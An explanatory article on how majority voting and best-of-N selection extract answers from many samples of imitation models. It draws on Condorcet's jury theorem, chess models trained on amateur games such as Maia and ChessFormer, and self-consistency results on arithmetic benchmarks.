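# Majority voting and best-of-N selection over samples from imitation models

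## How a vote or a ranking picks one answer from many samples

Majority voting and best-of-N selection are two ways to get a single answer from many outputs of one AI model. A language model draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so asking it the same question twice can produce two different answers. Majority voting returns the most common answer. Best-of-N selection scores every output and returns the one with the highest score.

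A model trained to imitate people, whether in writing or in chess, reproduces their mistakes along with their knowledge. Some of these mistakes are slips, such as dropping a minus sign or misreading a digit, and others are mistaken beliefs that nearly everybody holds. Whether a vote or a ranking can remove the errors and keep the knowledge depends a good deal on which kind the model has learned. Part of the mathematics behind this goes back to a 1785 theorem about juries.

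### Samples as a crowd

An imitation model is a model trained to predict what people wrote or did. The most familiar kind is the pretrained language model, or base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of mostly human text. At each word, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the human author used. Averaged over many examples, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 30% of people finish some sentence with "twelve", the ideal model gives "twelve" a probability of 0.30. A model that put all its probability on the most common ending would receive a large penalty whenever someone wrote a different one.

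Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, turn this into a picture of a crowd. Each piece of training text came from an author in some state z (beliefs, mood, aims) that the data does not record. The distribution of human continuations u in a context c is therefore a mixture over authors:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

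Drawing one sample from a model that matches this distribution is equivalent to picking a possible author at random and then sampling something they might write, so a hundred samples resemble the work of a hundred authors. A short question does little to narrow down who might be answering, so the samples vary roughly as people's answers do.

The match is exact only in an ideal limit, with representative data and training run to convergence, and web text is hardly representative. Kang and colleagues tested how good the approximation is on five collections of dialogue, using seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters and the assistant version of each. A model that has captured the human distribution should assign about the same probability to human text as to its own. The base models came close to this, while the assistants assigned very high probability to their own outputs and markedly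 lower probability to human text. But conversation has no correct answers to check against, so these results support the crowd picture more directly for how people talk than for how they do arithmetic.

### What later training does to the crowd

Most people never use a model in that raw state. Developers give it instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. They usually also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. The reward may reflect human ratings or come from a program that checks the answer.

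Instruction tuning can reduce the variety among a model's samples. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares ten samples per question from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. When outputs with similar wording were grouped together, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the tuned model 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's samples fell into a single group on 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base model. The grouping relied on shared word pairs, so two phrasings of the same answer could be put in different groups, and 9.26 probably overstates how many different answers the base model gave.

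A vote over a tuned model's samples can settle on a different answer from the one a human crowd would give. If tuning only shifted probability towards the answers a model already favoured, a change known as sharpening, the most frequent answer would stay the same. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, have evidence that tuning does more than sharpen. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each response. Instruction tuning worsened the predictions by an average effect size of 0.11, and training for reasoning by 0.14 (Cohen's d, on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small). For instruction tuning, the gap grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family of models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. If the tuned models had merely become more deterministic, their top choice should have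 matched the human response at least as often as before, but it matched less often. Training often aims for this difference, and the gap was among the largest on reasoning tasks, where human heuristics and biases lead to errors.

*SimBench* (2025) compared 13 pairs of base and tuned models. The base models came closer to the distribution of human answers on questions where people disagree, and the tuned models came closer where people largely agree. Tuning therefore does not move models away from human answers in all cases, and a mistake that most people share could plausibly survive it.

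Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning against an answer-checking program changes a model. In the mathematical tests of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the trained models beat their base versions when each had only a few attempts per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems at least once. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models the training as an exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each solution strategy in the base model by an exponential factor and rescales, favouring some strategies at the expense of others. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), reviewing the dispute, cites a count in which only 0–1% of the problems on two mathematics benchmarks were solved by the trained model but not by the base model. Even if training only reweights the base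 model's existing strategies, it can change the result of a vote, because a correct answer that came second in the base model may come first after training.

### The two procedures

*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines majority voting and best-of-N selection as functions that take a batch of outputs and return one.

1. Put the question to the model N times, keeping each attempt hidden from the others.
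2. Extract the final answer from each output by a fixed rule, such as taking the number after "the answer is".
3. Count the occurrences of each distinct answer and return the most frequent, choosing at random in a tie.

Majority voting is strictly speaking a plurality vote, because the most common answer wins even if it makes up only 30% of the samples. Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters but hard for computer programs, since two programs can do the same job without sharing a line of code.

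Majority voting is called self-consistency when each sample contains a chain of written reasoning and the vote counts only the final answers. The name comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. Several chains can end in the same answer, and their probabilities add up, so the winning answer may not be the one at the end of the single most probable chain.

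Best-of-N starts with the same N samples, scores each whole output, and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from a checker, a procedure that reliably decides whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a complete test suite. It can also come from a learned scorer, a model trained to estimate quality, which can be wrong. Alternatively, a language model can read all the outputs and choose one. Best-of-N does not need to match answers with one another, so it also works for programs, proofs and essays.

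### Independent draws and Condorcet's jury

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. If the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, greater than one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that when each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.753 among 11 voters and 0.979 among 101. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

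Human juries don't fit the independence premise well. Jurors hear the same witnesses and share a language and many assumptions, so they tend to err together even if they never speak. One fix is to treat the votes as independent *given* the shared circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more of the circumstances one holds fixed, the more plausible independence becomes, but the harder it is to maintain that voters are right more often than not. In some cases, the fixed circumstances will include misleading evidence, and most voters will go wrong.

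Repeated samples from one model are an extreme case of that trade-off. Once the question and the sampling settings are fixed, the samples share the same model, wording and probabilities, and differ only in their random draws. Ordinary sampling makes each draw afresh, so the samples are independent given the question.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked this on 500 competition mathematics problems. In each of five separate sessions, they drew 256 samples per problem from a small instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They then looked for more drift in a problem's success rate between sessions than chance would produce. The drift they measured implied a correlation of about 0.0007 between samples on a given problem. When all the problems were pooled, the correctness of two samples on the same problem correlated at 0.40, simply because some problems are harder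 than others.

None of this protects the vote from a shared human mistake. A misconception shared by jurors correlates their votes, whereas in an imitation model it gives a wrong answer a high probability on every draw. The samples can be independent and still mostly wrong, so Condorcet's second premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, may fail on any given question.

That premise is stronger than the vote requires. List and Goodin extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options. With many voters, the correct option wins if each voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any other single option. An option with probability 0.26 can win against three others at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24, but margins that thin require a very large electorate.

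The difference is large in practice. In Bay and Yearick's data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most frequent one on 45% of the problems. More than half of the vote's eventual successes came from problems the model usually got wrong, where the correct answer still won because the wrong answers were split among several alternatives.

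### How fast the vote settles

The modal answer is the answer a model gives most often to a question. As the number of samples N grows, the share of samples with each answer approaches that answer's probability, by the law of large numbers, so the vote converges on the modal answer whether or not it is correct. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) states this convergence for the distribution at whatever temperature the user has chosen (temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the word probabilities). A low temperature can therefore change the mix of sampled answers before the vote.

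How many samples convergence takes depends on the lead. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derive a bound by taking the rivals one at a time. Let the top answer have probability p1 and some rival pk. Each new sample increases the top answer's lead over that rival by one with probability p1, reduces it by one with probability pk, and otherwise leaves it alone. The rival can deny the top answer a win only if the lead after N samples is zero or negative. For any positive number t, the probability of that is at most the average value of e^(−t × lead). Because the draws are independent, this average is a single-draw factor raised to the Nth power:

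(p1 e^(−t) + pk e^t + 1 − p1 − pk)^N

The choice t = ½ ln(p1/pk) makes the bracket as small as possible, namely 1 − (√p1 − √pk)². Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the rival ties or overtakes with probability at most exp(−N(√p1 − √pk)²). Adding up these probabilities for all the rivals gives the result:

P(the vote picks the top answer) ≥ 1 − Σ exp(−N(√p1 − √pk)²), with the sum over every k from 2 upwards.

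If the leading answer has probability 0.40 and a rival has 0.10, the squared difference of their square roots is 0.10, and 30 samples bring that rival's term in the bound down to 5%. Against a rival at 0.35, the squared difference is only about 0.0017, and reaching 5% takes roughly 1,800 samples. The bound is conservative. For three answers at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, List and Goodin's exact calculation gives the leader a clear win with probability 0.410 at 11 voters, 0.692 at 101 and 0.965 at 1,001, where the bound guarantees only 0.81. Even a better proof could not remove the need for many samples when the gap is small, though. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that in the worst case the number of samples must grow as one over the square of the gap between the top two answers' probabilities, so halving the gap quadruples the number of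 samples needed.

By the same mathematics, if a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer is at most exp(−N(√pk − √p1)²), which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

### Two questions with the same accuracy

A model might answer each of two questions correctly on 40% of its samples. On the first question, the other 60% is spread over six wrong answers at 10% each. On the second, all 60% falls on one wrong answer. If a test draws only one sample per question, the model's expected accuracy is the same on both.

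With three votes, the correct answer is more likely to win on the first question than on the second. On both questions, it wins if it appears three times (probability 0.064) or twice (0.288), for a total of 0.352. It cannot win the second question with a single vote, because the other two votes go to the same wrong answer. On the first question, the other two votes may go to different wrong answers. This three-way tie has probability 0.36, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer a third of the time, which adds 0.12 and brings the total to 0.472. The gap between the two questions grows with more samples.

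| Samples | Vote, errors scattered | Vote, errors on one answer | Best-of-N with a perfect checker, either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.352 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 0.596 | 0.317 | 0.922 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.021 | above 0.999 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The errors on the first question are idiosyncratic. They differ from person to person, so no single wrong answer gets enough votes to win. The error on the second is systematic, meaning that many people make the same mistake, so the wrong answers concentrate on one value. Voting reinforces a systematic error only when that error is more common than the correct answer. If 35% of samples share a mistake and 40% are correct, a vote will eventually reject the mistake, but a lead this narrow requires about a thousand samples.

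The last column does not depend on how the wrong answers are distributed, because a perfect checker needs only one correct sample among the N. The probability of getting at least one is 1 − 0.6^N. Averaged over a set of questions, this probability is called coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample among the N. On Bay and Yearick's mathematics problems, coverage reached 0.88 at 256 samples, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 0.45 after about 64.

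The score determines how much of that gap best-of-N can close. On the second question, a score that ranks outputs at random leaves accuracy at 0.40 for any N. A score that ranks each output by how many other samples agree with it gives the same result as the vote. A learned scorer can do worse than either if it has learned the same error as the model. If it always ranks the popular wrong answer above the correct one, best-of-5 succeeds only when all five samples are correct, which happens about 1% of the time.

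## Chess models trained on amateur games

Chess is a good test of voting because people and models can earn ratings on the same scale. A model trained only on weak players' games can play a few hundred rated games to find out whether it is stronger than they are. Chess engines far stronger than any human can also grade individual moves, which helps to distinguish one person's slip from a mistake that most players of that strength would make.

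### Maia and the committee

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human chess moves. Each network learned from 12 million games played within a single band of 100 rating points on Lichess, a free chess website where the mean rating was 1525. Maia 1100 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199, and Maia 1900 from players rated 1900 to 1999. The training data excluded the fastest types of game and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, because people short of time may play almost at random. The data therefore lacked some of the noisiest human errors.

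A Maia network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, and Maia plays the most probable one. It does not search through possible replies and counter-replies as ordinary engines do. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Without search, the top move matched the human's move in 46% to 53% of positions, depending on the network and the players' rating band.

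In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, their announcement on Lichess, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that each network plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out, though it still makes a lot of human-like blunders. They offered this averaging as an explanation but did not test it.

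Playing the network's most probable move gives the same result as a majority vote over a very large number of sampled moves, because the vote converges on that move. A chess program does not need to draw the samples, since the network gives the probabilities of all legal moves in one pass.

Lowering the temperature leads to the same move. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a network gives one move probability 0.40 and the runner-up 0.35, the first is 1.14 times as likely as the second at τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 it is 3.8 times as likely, and at τ = 0.001 about 10^58 times.

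A single move sampled from an imitation model should be a mistake about as often as a person's move is. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tested this on positions where the human player was in time trouble. People blundered in 11.6% of these positions. Moves sampled from a network that had the clock times as an input were blunders 11.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for a network without them. With the right inputs, single samples can nearly match the human error rate, so any improvement has to come from how the program chooses among the sampled moves.

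### When the top move beats every player in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalized the committee idea as theorems. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data, where an "expert" is anyone whose moves are in the data, including beginners.

Let there be k experts, and let expert i play move y in position x with probability f_i(y | x). For each position in the data, chance picks one of the experts, all equally likely, and that expert chooses the move. A model with unlimited data and capacity then learns the average of the experts:

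f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

A reward r(x, y) measures how good move y is in position x, and R(f) is the average reward when the moves come from f. Their first result is that plain sampling from f̄ cannot beat the best expert. Each draw from f̄ is in effect the move of a randomly chosen expert, so the reward is an average too, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

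The proof assumes that in every position, the data is equally likely to come from any of the experts. If each player instead contributed more of the data in positions they play well, sampling alone might come out ahead, but the paper leaves that case open.

Near-zero temperature removes the obstacle. Write f_max for the rule that always plays the top move of f̄, splitting ties evenly. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of every other move vanishes, so the average reward of sampling at temperature τ approaches R(f_max). It follows that if f_max beats every expert, sampling at any temperature below some threshold does so as well. The converse also holds. (The paper's formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves, where common practice applies it to their logarithms. The two versions differ at intermediate temperatures and agree in the limit.)

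This theorem does not establish whether f_max beats the experts. That depends on whether the most popular move is good, and the paper gives two conditions under which it is.

In the first case, a single expert makes random mistakes. The expert plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all legal moves, including the best one. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and a position has 30 legal moves, one of them best. The player chooses the best move with probability 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13, and each of the others with probability 0.03. Because the best move is the most probable, the top-move rule always selects it, even though the player finds it only about one time in eight.

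The other condition is complementary skill. Each of the k experts plays perfectly in one class of positions and at random everywhere else. With ten experts and 30 legal moves, the averaged probabilities are again 0.13 for the best move and 0.03 for each of the others, so the ten experts give the model the same data as one player who moves at random nine times in ten. The theorem requires only that the test positions come from at least two of the classes, because if they all came from one, the expert in that class would already play perfectly and no model could do better.

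The average can even give the highest probability to a move that no individual expert favours. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each choose a wrong move most of the time, but not the same one. If each plays the best move with probability 0.45 and their own usual mistake with probability 0.55, the average gives the best move 0.45 and each mistake 0.275. A vote between the two players' favourite moves would not select the best move.

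Both sufficient conditions spread the errors evenly over all the moves, so no wrong move can become the most probable one. This assumption is about as favourable as possible. If the error is systematic, such as a tempting but bad capture that most players make, f_max plays the wrong move every time. The theorems are sound, but how far they apply to real chess depends on how much amateur error is spread evenly.

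### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained ChessFormer, a family of 50-million-parameter language models, on Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The input was a written record of each game's moves and result, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, which the researchers had first rated by having it play Maia bots on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

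At temperature 0.001, the models trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the below-1000 model closer to 1450. The usual rating formula gives a player with a 450-point lead an expected score of about 93%, so that model should score about this well against the best players in its training data. Both models surpassed their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature.

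ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, so a low temperature picks the most likely next character, which may not be the one that begins the most likely move. For example, if four knight moves have probability 0.1 each and one pawn move has 0.3, the model writes the letter for "knight" first, because the knight moves total 0.4. A low temperature therefore matches a vote over moves exactly for Maia but only approximately for ChessFormer.

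The gain per move was small. The researchers took 100 games by ChessFormer 1000 and, for every move it played, sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning was on average 2.15 percentage points higher for the low-temperature moves than for the alternatives, and over 5 points higher in some positions. Small gains like this add up because a single blunder can lose a game. These games averaged 38 moves, and a player who blunders on 5% of moves would get through a game of that length without a blunder only about 14% of the time.

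Even at temperature 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 played Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. A third of its moves were outside Stockfish's top five. Many positions have several good moves, so these are not all mistakes, but much of the amateurs' weakness clearly remained after the vote.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions that occurred more than 100 times, roughly 2,700 to 3,200 per dataset. For each position they computed the entropy of the moves people played, scaled so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means all legal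 moves are equally common. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose, as it should if their explanation is right.

This is fairly weak support. Positions that recur so often come mostly from openings and endgames, and entropy counts disagreement among good moves as much as disagreement among bad ones. The three datasets also differ in both skill and diversity. A limit in the network itself could produce the same pattern, since a small model that isn't given the board position might stall near a rating of 1500 regardless of whose games it was trained on. The researchers did vary diversity directly in a toy problem, where five experts sorted points into ten classes using noisy copies of the true rule. The model beat the best expert when the noise was high and the temperature low, but the experts' noise was independent by construction.

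Another model gives a cleaner measure of how much choosing the top move adds to playing strength. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a network called Allie on human games from all levels, with the players' ratings as an input. Versions of Allie, along with Maia, then played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. The table gives each program's estimated strength against players near the two ends of the rating scale.

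| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Allie, sampled moves, set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move, set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Maia, network nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie with search, set to the opponent's rating | 1196 | 2528 |

Against the weaker players, sampled Allie performed close to their level and Maia about 150 points above it. This fits the idea that a majority vote plays better than its individual members, although the two programs differ in much besides how they choose moves. Against the stronger players, the two versions of Allie without search had nearly the same rating setting, and choosing the top move instead of sampling added about 120 points. Neither version came near 2500. At that level, the sampled moves are already worse than those of the people they imitate,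 so the samples don't faithfully represent those players even before any vote is taken.

### Mistakes that survive the vote

The Maia networks' predictions can show which errors a committee keeps. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, a tempting but wrong pawn move, b6, remains the predicted choice up to a rating of about 1500, so a vote among players below that level would pick it however many took part. Anderson and colleagues also report that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Maia's prediction is its top move, so in those cases the committee makes the same blunder. In the rest it picks another move, which may be good or a different mistake.

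The University of Toronto CSSLab, the research group behind Maia, describes this as a surprise. Weaker players might have mixed good moves with random blunders, which no model could have predicted. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether more than 10% of the people who reached a common position had blundered there. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network was right 76.9% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Some positions therefore lead many people to blunder. But a mistake that 10% of players make will usually lose a vote, so majority voting would repeat only some of these blunders.

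Some broader human habits survive as well. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, collected 10,000 positions where Maia 1900 recommended a different move from Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. Maia chose captures, checks and castling moves more often than Leela did, and chess writers have described all three as human biases that can hide better moves. Maia also made fewer moves on the sides of the board, but it was no less likely than Leela to move backwards. A capture is often the right move, and the comparison with Leela cannot show whether the vote made these habits stronger or weaker than they are in individual players.

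A wrong top move in one Maia network may be a quirk of that network rather than a common human error, because the nine networks were trained separately. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced them with one network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in about 1% of positions for the original networks and 27% for Maia-2, so much of the variation between the original networks was probably noise from training.

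Maia-2 also gives the closest thing to a count of errors that majority voting would preserve at one rating but correct at a higher one. In about 22% of positions, its top move is suboptimal up to some rating and optimal at every rating above it. Adding more votes from players below that rating would not correct the error, but taking votes from players above it would. The figure includes moves that are only slightly worse than the best, so it overstates the share of serious mistakes. Maia-2 also assigned higher probability than Maia 1900 to the blunders people made, which suggests that some errors that seemed random under the older network had a pattern.

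A test on chess puzzles suggests that some errors persist across rating levels. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 ran three of the original Maia networks on 20,552 puzzles, each with at least 20,000 human attempts. When only full solutions counted, Maia 1100 performed at a puzzle rating of 1336, Maia 1500 at 1362 and Maia 1900 at 1363. When a correct first move was enough, the figures were 1411, 1434 and 1435. The blogger had hoped to grade mistakes by finding the weakest network that avoided them, but gave up because the networks usually either all found the right move or all missed it.

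This is an amateur analysis, and puzzle ratings and game ratings are different scales, so the scores do not mean that Maia 1900 plays like a 1363-rated person. The shared misses may not be human ones either, because puzzles reward calculating several moves ahead, which people can do and a network without search largely cannot. The blogger also noted that the Lichess ratings of the Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 bots were within 200 points of each other, although their training bands are 800 points apart. The weaker network had therefore gained at least 600 points more than the stronger one, relative to its band. This fits the idea that weak players' errors are more scattered and so cancel more easily, though a common limit on what the networks can calculate would also narrow the gap.

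More recent models of human play have improved mainly at predicting moves. Maia-3, presented in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matches the human move 57.1% of the time. Its design is unrelated to the earlier ChessFormer. In *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), adding the previous 20 moves as an input raised accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the time control and the clock raised it by another 2.38. Some of the variation between players that seems random therefore depends on the game they are in, and the most common move can change with it. But these accuracy figures do not show how many of the matched moves were mistakes, so they do not establish which errors a vote would remove.

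Search removed some of the errors that Allie made when it played its most probable move. In games run by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, Allie with search reached a rating of 2528 against players rated about 2500, compared with 2260 for its top move alone. The search tried an average of about 50 continuations per move and judged the resulting positions with a part of the network that had learned to predict who would win. Both the move probabilities and these predictions were learned from human games alone, so those games contained enough information for search to avoid some errors that came from picking the most popular move.

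## Arithmetic and word problems

A school word problem has one right answer, usually a number, so researchers can count the errors that majority voting corrects. Chess moves are harder to grade because a position can have several good ones, and evaluating them takes a strong engine.

### The self-consistency experiment

The four language models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2022 came close to pure imitation models. PaLM (540 billion parameters) had learned to predict web pages, books, news, code and social media posts. LaMDA (137 billion) had learned from web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, and UL2 (20 billion) by filling in gaps in text. The fourth was GPT-3 (175 billion), in two versions from OpenAI's Codex series, which specialised in code. The researchers did no further training. For arithmetic, they put eight problems with hand-written solutions before each question, and the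 model continued in the same style. These examples steered the models towards step-by-step working, and a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 favoured likelier words, so the samples varied somewhat less than human answers would.

Each vote used 40 sampled solutions, and the published figures are averages over ten such runs. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single solution by taking the most probable word at every step. Each table cell gives the accuracy of greedy decoding and then of the vote, in percent.

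| Benchmark | UL2 | LaMDA | PaLM | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 4.1 → 7.3 | 17.1 → 27.7 | 56.5 → 74.4 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| MultiArith (short sums in words) | 10.7 → 15.0 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 96.2 → 100.0 |
| AQuA (algebra, five options) | 23.6 → 26.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 52.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (five options) | 51.4 → 55.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 79.0 → 81.5 |
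| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 53.3 → 54.9 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 73.4 → 79.8 |

With majority voting, PaLM solved 74.4% of GSM8K problems, beating the previous record of 55%, which was set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 and a second model trained to rank its solutions. UL2 gained only about three points on the same problems. It solved about 4% of them with greedy decoding, and a model that weak seldom gives the right answer more often than any single wrong answer.

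Most of the improvement came from the first few samples. On AQuA, UL2 scored 19.7% with one random sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with 40. One random sample did worse than greedy decoding (23.6%), so part of the gain from voting only made up for the accuracy lost to random sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, since accuracy levels off quickly in most cases.

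### Counting the votes on one question

In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travelled between the stops. PaLM's greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40, leaving out the last 15 miles. Wang and colleagues print two of the sampled solutions, and both reach 25. One calculates 60 − 20 − 15, and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and subtracts 20. A majority vote over the printed samples therefore gives 25, and would still do so if the greedy answer were counted. Wang and colleagues chose this example to show voting correcting a greedy error, so it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

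The two correct solutions take different routes but reach the same number. Wrong solutions are less likely to agree, because slips at different steps usually lead to different numbers. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a solver gets each one right with probability 0.85. The solver gets all eight right with probability 0.85⁸, or about 0.27, so it fails nearly three times in four. But a wrong answer caused by a slip at one particular step, with the other seven right, has probability at most 0.15 × 0.85⁷, or about 0.05. If different slips lead to different numbers, the right answer is more than five times as common as any wrong answer, and a vote finds it easily.

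A shared misreading is harder to outvote. If a fraction m of solvers misread the question in the same way and then calculate as well as everyone else, their answer has probability 0.27m, against 0.27(1 − m) for the right one. Once more than half of them misread it, the vote picks the wrong answer however good their arithmetic is. Another of the printed examples shows what such a misreading might look like. A book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount, and the question asks for the original price. PaLM's greedy solution took 75% of $19.50, which applies the discount a second time. Both printed samples correctly divided by 0.75 and got $26, but many people might make the greedy solution's mistake.

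Several of the experiments fit this account. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the worked examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a majority vote over 40 samples still reached 23.4%. Many of the errors that the bad examples caused must have been spread across different wrong answers. When the examples contained only equations, the vote added just 1.5 points, from 5.0% to 6.5%. The researchers attribute this small gain to the short solutions, which leave little room for different ways of reasoning.

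*StrategyQA* questions are yes-or-no, so all wrong samples give the same answer, and a vote helps only where the model is usually right. PaLM still gained 6.3 points from voting, so greedy decoding must have failed on many questions that most samples answered correctly.

Majority voting also counts final answers regardless of the reasoning behind them. On a multiple-choice science question about which month Florida has the most sunlight energy available, both printed samples correctly chose June, but for the wrong reason, that the Earth or Florida is closer to the sun then. The Earth is closest to the sun in early January, and the tilt of its axis causes the seasons. The greedy solution was roughly right about the distance but wrongly chose December.

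Majority voting can add little on longer tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examines AI agents, models that take a series of actions before they answer. A vote over three runs added only 0 to 2 percentage points to accuracy, because an early wrong action tended to commit the agent to the same wrong answer. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning sign. For three of the four models, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points when the agent answered only if all three runs agreed, which happened on 54–62% of the questions.

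### Coverage rises after the vote has settled

Forty samples are too few to tell whether voting would keep improving with many more. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew 10,000 solutions per problem from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3-Instruct. They used 128 randomly chosen problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

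These N samples per problem are enough to calculate coverage for any smaller budget of k samples. If c of the N solutions to a problem are correct, a random selection of k of them contains no correct one with probability C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Coverage at k is one minus this probability, averaged over the problems.

On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried picking an answer without a checker, using a plain vote, best-of-N with a learned scorer, and a vote weighted by the scorer. The most any of these methods improved over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. That is about one more problem solved out of 128, compared with about twenty more for coverage. According to the paper's abstract, these methods plateau beyond several hundred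 samples, but in its detailed results they plateau at around 100.

Bay and Yearick later calculated the accuracy of majority voting on GSM8K from the published samples. The MATH figure in the third column is for the best of the three selection methods.

| Problems and model | One sample | Vote or best selection method | Coverage at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 87% | 100% |
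| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 41% | 98% |

Coverage can still rise long after the majority answer has stopped changing, because the ten-thousandth sample on a problem may be the first correct one. Problems that the model almost never solves make the rise slow. Bay and Yearick show that if the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved falls roughly as N^(−α), where α is small when many problems are very hard. Halving that share takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or four times as many when α = 0.5. Brown and colleagues fitted a related formula, coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b), which described most of their models and tasks well, though not all.

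Base models show the same rise from a much lower starting point. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, gave the right final answer to 0.27% of the MATH competition problems with one sample and to 57% at least once in 10,000 samples.

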